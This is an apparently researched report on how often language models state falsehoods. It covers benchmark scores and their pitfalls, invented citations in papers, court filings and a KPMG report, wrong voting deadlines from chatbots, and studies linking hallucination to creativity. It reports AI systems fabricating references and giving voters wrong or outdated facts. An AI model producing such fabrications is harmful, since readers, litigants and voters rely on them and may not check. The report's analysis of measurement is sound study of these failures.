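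Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, which the launch announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. But its net score was zero or lower, so it answered at most about 22% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered many more correctly, with hallucination rates over three times as high.

By mid-2026, Artificial Analysis had recorded 57% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than any model had reached at launch. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86%, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly (86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly) and had a net score of about 20.

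| Version 1 of the test | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (November 2025) | about a third | about 32% | 48% | just above 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (November 2025) | 22% at most | 20–28% | 26% or 28% | 0 or below |
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 57% | about 37% | 86% | about 20 |

GPT-5.5 had by far the highest net score of these three, but it also gave the most wrong answers. Per 100 questions, it gave over 20 more right answers than Claude Opus 4.1 and about five more wrong ones.

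No model led in every subject. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. An overall score can therefore be a poor guide for someone who cares about one subject.

### The change of version

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that it had made public or that had become too easy to show differences between models, revised ambiguous or incorrect ones, and added new ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, lists 3,000 questions for this version, all private. Each model answers each question once, without tools.

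Net scores were on average 2 points lower on the new version, but the median difference was only 0.6. Some models must therefore have lost much more than others, so no fixed correction would make the two versions comparable.

For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the tester removes 20 easy ones that it got right. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% although the model has not changed. Its hallucination rate stays the same, because that rate leaves out questions the model got right. But new or revised questions can change the hallucination rate too, so it would be a mistake to join the old and new figures into one line for any of the three measures.

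When version 1.1 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, with an accuracy of 79%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, by Artificial Analysis, placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy. These results come from the same version of the test, so the rise from 48 to 67 in under six weeks reflects a real difference between models.

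### What 57% and 4% mean to a user

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 did not get about 21 right, and it gave wrong answers to about 12 of those, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Its published accuracy and net score are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%. These rates cover only the questions each model did not get right, so they do not mean that Fable 5.2 makes up more than half of its answers or that Carbon is 14 times as reliable.

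Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, makes a mistake of this kind by reporting that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly. Carbon hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions, and that share depends on its accuracy. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The third-highest net score on the leaderboard is 64, and Carbon is not in the top three, so its accuracy can't be above about 66%.

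| Per 100 questions, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Wrong | 12 | about 2 |
| Abstained or partly right | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 43 to 64 |

Fable 5.2 usually answers these questions correctly. When it doesn't, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. Excluding partly right answers, about one in eight of its answers is wrong. Carbon leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer, but only 2% to 5% of the answers it gives are wrong.

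Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Fable 5.2 has the higher net score. The two models would tie at a penalty between 1.2 and 3.5 points per error, depending on Carbon's accuracy. Fable 5.2 might be a reasonable choice for checking quiz trivia, but someone looking up drug doses should probably prefer Carbon, and should still check its answers.

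The hallucination rate can also rise as a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered five of the nine questions on which it had abstained or been partly right, and still got the same 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because 12 of the 16 questions it didn't get fully right would be errors. The new version of the company's main ranking reduces this effect by giving accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate (10% of the total against 5%). The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is a safer measure for comparing models over time.

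### Retesting published findings

AA-Omniscience covers only about a year. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) looked further back. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding "expired" if the fitted effect in September 2026 was a fifth or less of the original.

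By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, then searched for every work it cited. Of these, 55% did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented citations in frontier models as at or approaching zero.

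This is the clearest long-term improvement on any test here, but a finding can count as "expired" while models still invent about one citation in nine, since a fifth of 55% is 11%. "Expired" also describes the trend across models, and Queen and Zou note that some individual models still fabricate citations. A real reference may also not support the claim it is cited for, as often happened on HalluHard even when the models could search.

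Models still made up facts about niche subjects and told programmers to install code packages that did not exist, though less often than before. The contrast with citations fits the statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues, since niche facts are more likely than references to appear only once in the training text. This is only weak support, because the same pattern would appear if developers had worked harder on citations, which had caused them more public embarrassment.

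The retest is also a reason to check the date of the model in any paper on hallucination. Turner complains about a tool for searching scientific literature that was presented as inventing fewer citations than a frontier model, although the model was GPT-4o, which was long out of date by then. A low rate for the newest models also doesn't show that the rate is low for the older or smaller ones that many products still use.

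### Summaries and developers' own figures

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard of how often models' summaries contain claims that the source document does not support. A detection program identifies these summaries. According to Lenz, a fact-checking site, many models on the leaderboard had hallucination rates under 6% on 17 March 2026. Amazon's Nova Micro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini were all at 5.5%, or about one summary in 18.

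Nova Micro and GPT-5.4 mini are small models that would be poor choices for answering obscure questions from memory. They can do well on this test because the document contains all the facts they need. A good score on summaries is therefore little evidence that a model will avoid inventing a birthday. The test also would not penalise a model for repeating a mistake in the document.

A different test of the same skill can give a much higher failure rate. Lenz also quotes results from FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind test of answers based on supplied documents, on which the best model listed scored 83.6%. About 16% of its answers failed, nearly three times the 5.5% on Vectara's leaderboard. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, so the figure doesn't show how current models perform. The difference between 16% and 5.5% isn't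 evidence of progress either, because the two tests use different documents, tasks and graders.

Developers' own reports are useful because they compare a new model with its predecessor under the same conditions. In Anthropic's 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than its predecessor but had almost the same net score, so the extra answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. The card gives no evidence that the new model had become better at choosing when to answer, though accuracy alone would have made the change look like a straightforward gain.

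OpenAI's figures for claims in biographies, which fall as low as 1.0% with web access, can't be compared with Anthropic's because they are percentages of claims, whereas Anthropic's are percentages of questions.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. It tests 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The main score is the share of families on which a model succeeds consistently across versions and repeated attempts.

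Consistency is a much harder standard than accuracy on one attempt. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, it has only an 89% chance of getting all four right (0.97⁴). These were the results for the top five models:

| Standard | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly on one attempt | 96–98% |
| Families solved at least once in several attempts | 100% |
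| Families solved every time | 80.5–92.4% |

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best model failed roughly one in 13 families of easy questions, though Rojas describes this as one easy question in 13. On single attempts, the top five models fail between one time in 50 and one in 25. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80.1 percentage points between the share of families it solved at least once and the share it solved every time.

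The prompts also overrepresent easy questions that models get wrong. Each family of prompts was based on a seed prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. Error rates on ordinary easy questions should therefore be lower.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs has misread a picture rather than invented a fact, but its answer is still false, and the user may have no warning. Recall tests such as AA-Omniscience don't measure this kind of error, and a model that abstained perfectly on facts it had never learned could still be wrong about something in front of it. The top models were capable of solving every family, so their remaining errors are failures of consistency. Answering several times and comparing the results could catch some of these,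 but it would take more computing.

### Knowledge, abstention and reasoning effort

On AA-Omniscience, the highest net scores have come mainly from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 got 79% right. If it had got all the other 21% wrong, its net score would have been 58, still above the 48 of October's leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Its actual score was 9 points higher because it abstained on some of those questions or got them partly right. GPT-5.5's high accuracy on the earlier version of the test did not come from abstaining, which it hardly ever did.

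Carbon's error rate is low mostly because it abstained. If it had answered the questions it skipped and got them all wrong, its net score would have been between −10 and 32 instead of between 43 and 64.

Size improves a model's knowledge much more than it reduces its hallucination rate. Among open models at the launch of AA-Omniscience, the largest tended to have the highest accuracy. But Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. On the current version of the test, the tiny LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate close to those of the two Gemini models with the lowest rates. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Fable 5.2's knowledge comes from size and how much from better training data or methods.

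Reasoning for longer has made little difference to recall, at least at the upper settings. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Implied wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | about 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | about 12% |

The highest setting gave about two more right answers per 100 questions and perhaps one fewer wrong answer. The table doesn't include low effort or no reasoning, where the difference might be larger. On the company's overall index, which includes programming and scientific work, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task.

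This is roughly what one would expect, because a model can often find a mistake in a calculation by working through it again, but it can't work out a birthday it never learned. Kelly and colleagues found a similar difference on their easy questions, where extra reasoning helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures. Longer reasoning could still help a model recognise that it doesn't know a fact and should abstain, but Fable 5.2's nearly constant share of wrong answers gives little sign of this.

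## Fabrication in real use: research papers, court filings and public information

Queen and Zou found that the newest models rarely invent citations. But in a large audit of research papers, the rate of invented citations was still rising when its data ended in August 2025. The amount of fabrication that reaches readers depends on how often models make things up, which models people use, how much they use them and whether anyone checks the output.

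### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three sites that post research before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The researchers looked for references whose titles do not exist:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for a close match in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found one for 95.1% of the references.
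2. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, removed references to anything other than academic work. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers improved the extraction of the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited it.

A title that fails all four steps may still be real, because some works are missing from the databases and some references are badly formatted. Such failures happened before chatbots existed, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess above that rate as hallucinated. For example, if 0.5% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.9% had none afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4%. The method estimates a total but doesn't identify which references are fake.

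It also attributes the whole increase to language models. The evidence is good but indirect. Papers whose abstracts show stronger signs of AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references, and so do subfields where such writing is common (a correlation of 0.44).

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
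| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December. The true number is probably higher, because the check doesn't count wrong authors, journals or dates if the title exists. The fourth step may also miss some invented titles, because Google Scholar lists works found only in other papers' references, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. The audit accepts an invented title once several papers have cited it.

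### Where the invented references are

Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Wholly fabricated papers account for little of the increase. The most likely explanation is that many authors accept some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

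Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. Last authors on affected arXiv papers, who are often the senior ones, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and 32% had published none. Real researchers named in invented references tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

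Screening removes few of these references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, but the manuscripts they reject contain several times as many invented references as those they accept. Still, 78.8% of the invented references get through. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

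An invented title is also one of the easiest hallucinations to detect, because a search usually shows whether the paper exists. The audit did not count citations of real papers for claims they do not make, an error that Zhao and colleagues believe is more common than invented titles.

### Court filings

In court, the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation. Since April 2025 the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has kept a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and most unproven allegations. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking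 hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Few lead to professional discipline. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction.

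One of the harsher orders came in *Lnu v. Blanche*. On 3 June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors, and the court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had used that motion to disclose their use of AI and apologise. It said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and the opposing side, and disclose where the error came from.

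Deleting the fake cases from a filing in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* did not solve the problem, because the filing still contained the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The $110,204 recorded against the lawyers is the largest sum Vaquill found in the American entries.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

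However, Charlotin finds some cases late. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than it held at the end of 2025. The figures for 2026 will probably rise too, and the 19% drop between the first and third quarters could shrink or disappear.

Errors also may not fall as much as fake cases do. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to concede. Searching for the cited case would not catch either mistake.

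### A consultancy report about AI

The accounting firm KPMG published a report on business uses of AI in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's claims about how they were using AI, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, found the errors, and the *Financial Times* verified them.

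GPTZero found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report on AI accurately cited real sources. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes the other 40 titles as fake, but GPTZero found that 28 of these citations gave a real source with a reworded title or invented details, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. KPMG said it was investigating and that it expects its staff to check content and verify sources, The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports. The report had been public for about eight months by then. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems repeat claims from a firm they consider credible.

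### Questions about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters ask. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

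About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could miss the deadline. Some of the errors may have come from old web pages, in which case the model repeated a statement that was once true instead of inventing one.

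Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the developers' replies to NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's statement concerned a separate NPR experiment, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, so it did not address the voting errors.

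Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of its own test questions about the midterms. These figures don't measure how often the models then answered correctly.

### How invented references can multiply while models improve

The number of invented references in print depends on how many references people ask models for, what share of those the models invent, and what share of the invented ones nobody removes. If the share invented falls from 20% to 5% while requests grow tenfold, models will invent two and a half times as many references as before.

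The evidence for wider use is strong. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to half in June 2026. In the audit, invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024, even as models were improving, and were most common where AI-assisted writing was most common.

The audit also gives direct evidence that people are not checking references. Authors had missed every invented reference it counted, and moderators and journals missed most of those they had a chance to catch. Asking a chatbot to check references is a poor substitute for searching for them. In *GhostCite* (2026), language models asked to judge whether citations were valid were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing.

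Older and cheaper models are a plausible cause, but little of the data identifies the model used. *GhostCite* tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of citations, so an author's choice of model could matter a great deal, but the audit cannot show which models authors used. In the court database, only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool, and about half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model.

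The evidence on search is mixed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that retrieval reduces invented references without eliminating them, and specialised legal research tools that search large databases have still made errors. But Zhao and colleagues suggest that the increase from mid-2024 may partly reflect the arrival of tools that search the web and compile citations automatically. The Decoder also says careless use of AI search may have caused KPMG's errors. Search could lower the error rate and still increase the total number of errors if people accept many more references without reading them.

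Publication delay explains much of the apparent contradiction. The audit ends in August 2025, and its papers were written even earlier, while Queen and Zou tested models released as late as September 2026, so both findings can be right. If better models are reducing the problem, the rate in papers should fall once work written with them is published. An audit of papers from 2026 and 2027 could test this.

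### Why a low error rate can make checking harder

Small fabrication rates add up when a document contains many claims. Articles in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven articles.

A low error rate also makes errors harder to find by spot checks. In 2023, 55% of the works that GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, so a user who looked up three of them had a 91% chance of finding at least one fake, assuming the errors were independent. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 3%. After several searches turn up no fakes, a user may reasonably stop checking, and any remaining fakes end up in the finished document.

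Fluent writing probably adds to this. An invented reference has a plausible title, authors and journal in the right format, so nothing about it gives anyone a reason to look it up. The audit shows only that nobody removed the reference, so it cannot separate this effect from haste or carelessness.

The harm from a fabrication depends on who is likely to notice it. Charlotin thinks there are not that many court cases involving fabrications, all things considered. Opponents and judges also have reason to look for them. A voter given the wrong registration deadline has no opponent checking the answer, and may not discover the mistake until it is too late to register.

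The voter's other sources may be wrong too. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The information-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. Whether chatbots leave voters worse informed depends on how often people get the deadline wrong without them, but the midterm test compared the AI products only with one another.

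## Whether less hallucination means less inventiveness

Methods that prevent invented references and wrong voting deadlines might also make models worse at producing new ideas. *Position: Reframing Hallucination* (2026) claims that they do, because penalising every departure from established facts "suppresses the stochastic exploration required for innovation". *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) had already urged researchers to use hallucination's creative potential as well as reduce its risks.

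To test the claim, a researcher could apply a method meant to reduce hallucination, confirm that the model produces fewer false statements, and compare the number and quality of its new ideas before and after. Ideally, the researcher would also find out which of the ideas were true. Each of the main experiments does only part of this.

### Three methods tested on code and stories

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to reduce hallucination: chain-of-verification, in which a model questions its own draft; DoLa, which favours words whose probability rises through the network's layers; and retrieval. They expected all three to make models less creative.

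Following the psychologist J. P. Guilford, they divided creativity into convergent thinking (solving the problem correctly) and divergent thinking (producing different ideas), and measured both on two tests.

The NeoCoder test has 199 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with about 30 human solutions. It forbids up to five programming techniques per problem. The convergent score is the share of programs that work and avoid the forbidden techniques. The divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions.

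In CS4, a model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of constraints it satisfies. GPT-5-mini judges both. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats itself, by multiplying together the shares of its two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. If those shares are 90%, 97% and 99%, the score is 86%.

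The table gives the change in divergent scores, relative to the same model without the method:

| Model | Chain-of-verification, code | Chain-of-verification, stories | DoLa, code | DoLa, stories | Retrieval, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | +5 to +8% | −2.5 to −1% | down to −8% | −3 to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4% | +5 to +8% | −1 to −0.5% | −3 to −2% | down to −5% |
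| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4% | not tested | −1 to −0.5% | not tested | −0.5 to +1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2% | about +2% | −2.5 to +3% | −3 to −2% | −2.5 to +2.5% |

Chain-of-verification mostly raised divergent scores, DoLa mostly lowered them, and retrieval had no consistent effect. Convergent scores hardly changed. Most of the differences were small. If 20% of a program's techniques were new, a relative fall of 2.5% would leave 19.5%.

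The results are weak evidence against the idea that every method of reducing hallucination makes a model less creative. Banerjee and colleagues report no hallucination rates, so the methods may not have made these models any more truthful on these tasks. A made-up story also has few facts to get wrong. The retrieval result may also reflect a poor match between the documents and the problems, because the program searched coding tutorials while the contest problems were presented as short stories.

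The divergent scores also don't measure whether the new material is any good. A program that fails every test can get the top score for using unfamiliar techniques, and a list of random words with no repeated pairs would score 100% for diversity. Chain-of-verification might raise such scores simply because the model has to rewrite its answer. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions lead the model to consider alternatives, but they did not isolate the cause.

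The researchers looked for the reason behind DoLa's effect. DoLa subtracts the influence of an early layer, and probes on the network's early layers predicted divergent answers better than probes on later ones. When they instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent scores did not fall. The researchers did not check whether the altered models also stated more falsehoods.

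### A trade-off inside two models

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, measured both sides, and their results are the best evidence for a trade-off. They studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three steps:

1. They disabled one component of the network at a time, either an attention head or part of another block, by fixing its output at its average value.
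2. They picked the ten components whose loss did the most damage to the model's scores on two story-writing tests.
3. They disabled each of these while the model answered factual questions, and compared the results with those for 200 components chosen at random.

Disabling some of the ten components raised factual accuracy far more than disabling random ones did. For instance, Llama had named Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, but with one attention head disabled it correctly named Jabba the Hutt.

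Some of the gain may come from answers that were more specific to the question rather than more truthful, because the scoring program accepted only listed wordings. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen first answered "clothing", which is true but did not count. With a component disabled, it answered "skirt", which the program accepted.

The researchers also looked for a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to creativity. They had each model write stories around three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", sometimes with an instruction to avoid the obvious plot about filling up a car. They took the average difference between the hidden states with and without that instruction as the direction.

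Pushing the hidden state in this direction lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 50.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 45.0% to 33.8% in the other. It raised the models' story scores, which measure how much the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next, by only 12% and 5%. Pushing it the opposite way raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0% but cut the story scores by about a quarter.

The direction that separates wrong answers from right ones was similar to the creativity direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Pushing either model away from the creativity direction also lowered its scores on two other tests, thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and listing unrelated words.

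Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural feature of how these models work, but their experiment applies one setting to every task. A developer could instead make a system push towards accuracy when a user asks for a fact but not when the user wants to brainstorm, much as developers already choose different temperatures for different tasks. Glazer and colleagues themselves suggest designs that separate the two modes.

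The models also had to answer every question with a word or phrase, so a "hallucination" here is any wrong answer. A model that hallucinated less by saying "I don't know" might not lose any creativity. Glazer and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off extends to larger models or to scientific ideas.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) also examines the trade-off layer by layer, but with a stricter measure of creativity. A model repeatedly answers a question that has several correct answers, and its score depends on the variety among the correct ones, so a falsehood can't count as creative. But a model can score well by recalling several known facts, without inventing anything.

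### When good ideas count as hallucinations

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested scientific ideas more directly with HIC-Bench, a benchmark of 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields. One task is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic jams. Six models gave ten answers of at most 70 tokens to each task.

Two of the tested models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also served as judges and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. It counts as a "defective hallucination" if the judges flag it as false, contrary to scientific principles or irrelevant to the task. All other answers are neutral.

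The researchers compared four prompts. The strict prompt asks for new ideas that are logically rigorous and grounded in current science. Two others add an instruction to think step by step or a summary of relevant principles from Wikipedia. The relaxed prompt drops the demands for grounding and rigour but still tells the model to avoid unsupported speculation. These are the averages over the six models:

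| Prompt | "Intelligent" | "Defective" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15.3% | 3.5% |
| Strict, step by step | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| Strict, with Wikipedia principles | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Relaxed | 22.8% | 1.9% |

The relaxed prompt increased "intelligent" answers and reduced "defective" ones in all six models. The largest gain in "intelligent" answers was in DeepSeek-R1, from 52.6% to 71.1%. Adding the Wikipedia principles reduced both kinds of answer in every model. That prompt told the models to rely mainly on the supplied principles, so the instruction may have narrowed their ideas more than the retrieved text did. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 also reduced both kinds in all five models that allowed the change.

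Yang and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to reduce bad hallucinations while keeping or increasing good ones. But an "intelligent hallucination" does not have to contain anything false. One of their examples is a proposal to weave supercapacitors into clothing to power wearable devices, which is a conjecture that a model can make without asserting anything untrue. An answer to the transport task that discussed working with local governments counted as "defective" because it was irrelevant, not because it was false. The results therefore show that a prompt can produce more ideas that are rated highly and fewer that are flagged, but not that falsehood contributes to the good ideas.

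Human experts checked 600 answers about artificial intelligence and agreed with 85.4% of the "intelligent" labels and 95.7% of the "defective" ones. The judges' opinions are therefore close to those of experts reading the same short proposals, but nobody built the devices to see whether they worked.

GPT-4o's results are also hard to interpret because it was both a judge and one of the models tested. It did best when the relaxed prompt was combined with examples of high-scoring answers, which raised its share of "intelligent" answers from 9.6% to 21.1%. The examples might have improved its ideas, or only led it to write the kind of answer that the judges score highly.

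### False descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Hallucinations Help?* that hallucinated text can improve predictions in drug discovery. They gave seven models a molecule's written formula and a description of the molecule, then asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it stops HIV from replicating. Some descriptions came from language models and contained many errors, while others consisted of facts from PubChem, a chemical database.

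The scores below are AUROCs multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than chance. They are averages over all seven models and five sets of questions:

| Description supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.6 |
| Written by MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules | 50.1 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 54.6 |
| Facts from PubChem | 58.3 |

GPT-4o's descriptions helped, but the true facts helped about twice as much. PubChem covered only 88% of the molecules, so the comparison is not exact.

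The exception was Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which scored 53.7 with GPT-4o's descriptions and 45.5 with the true facts. Without a description it scored 44.1, so it tended to get the answers the wrong way round. Swapping its "yes" and "no" would have given 55.9, higher than its score with the hallucinated text. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain, from 41.7 to 57.5 with descriptions by an older Llama model, but swapping its original answers would have given 58.3. The false text may have corrected a bias towards the wrong answer without giving either model useful information about chemistry.

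Even where the descriptions helped, the benefit may have come from their correct parts rather than their errors, since a description can get one feature of a molecule right and another wrong. Extra text of any kind might also change how a model answers. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing each description with a corrected version and with an equally long description of a different molecule.

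Yuan and colleagues instead varied the size of the model and the temperature used to generate the descriptions. Higher temperatures made the descriptions less accurate, yet the prediction scores stayed within about 3% of each other and showed no steady trend. If false statements were what improved the predictions, less accurate descriptions should have improved them more. This evidence is also imperfect, because the study measured accuracy as agreement with MolT5's descriptions, which can themselves be wrong.

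The researchers collected 18,872 cases in which a description led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct and more confident answer, and found that 85% of the descriptions contained errors about the molecule's structure. This would be evidence that the errors improved the answers only if such errors were less common in descriptions that did not help. The task also had fixed answers, so better predictions would not show that a model had become more inventive.

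### Do the scores measure discovery?

Training against hallucination could lower a model's novelty score and still lead to more discoveries, because an idea can be novel and false. Suppose that before the training, a model proposes 100 hypotheses. A judge rates 30 of them as highly original, and experiments confirm one of the 100. After the training, the model proposes another 100, of which the judge rates 15 as highly original and experiments confirm three.

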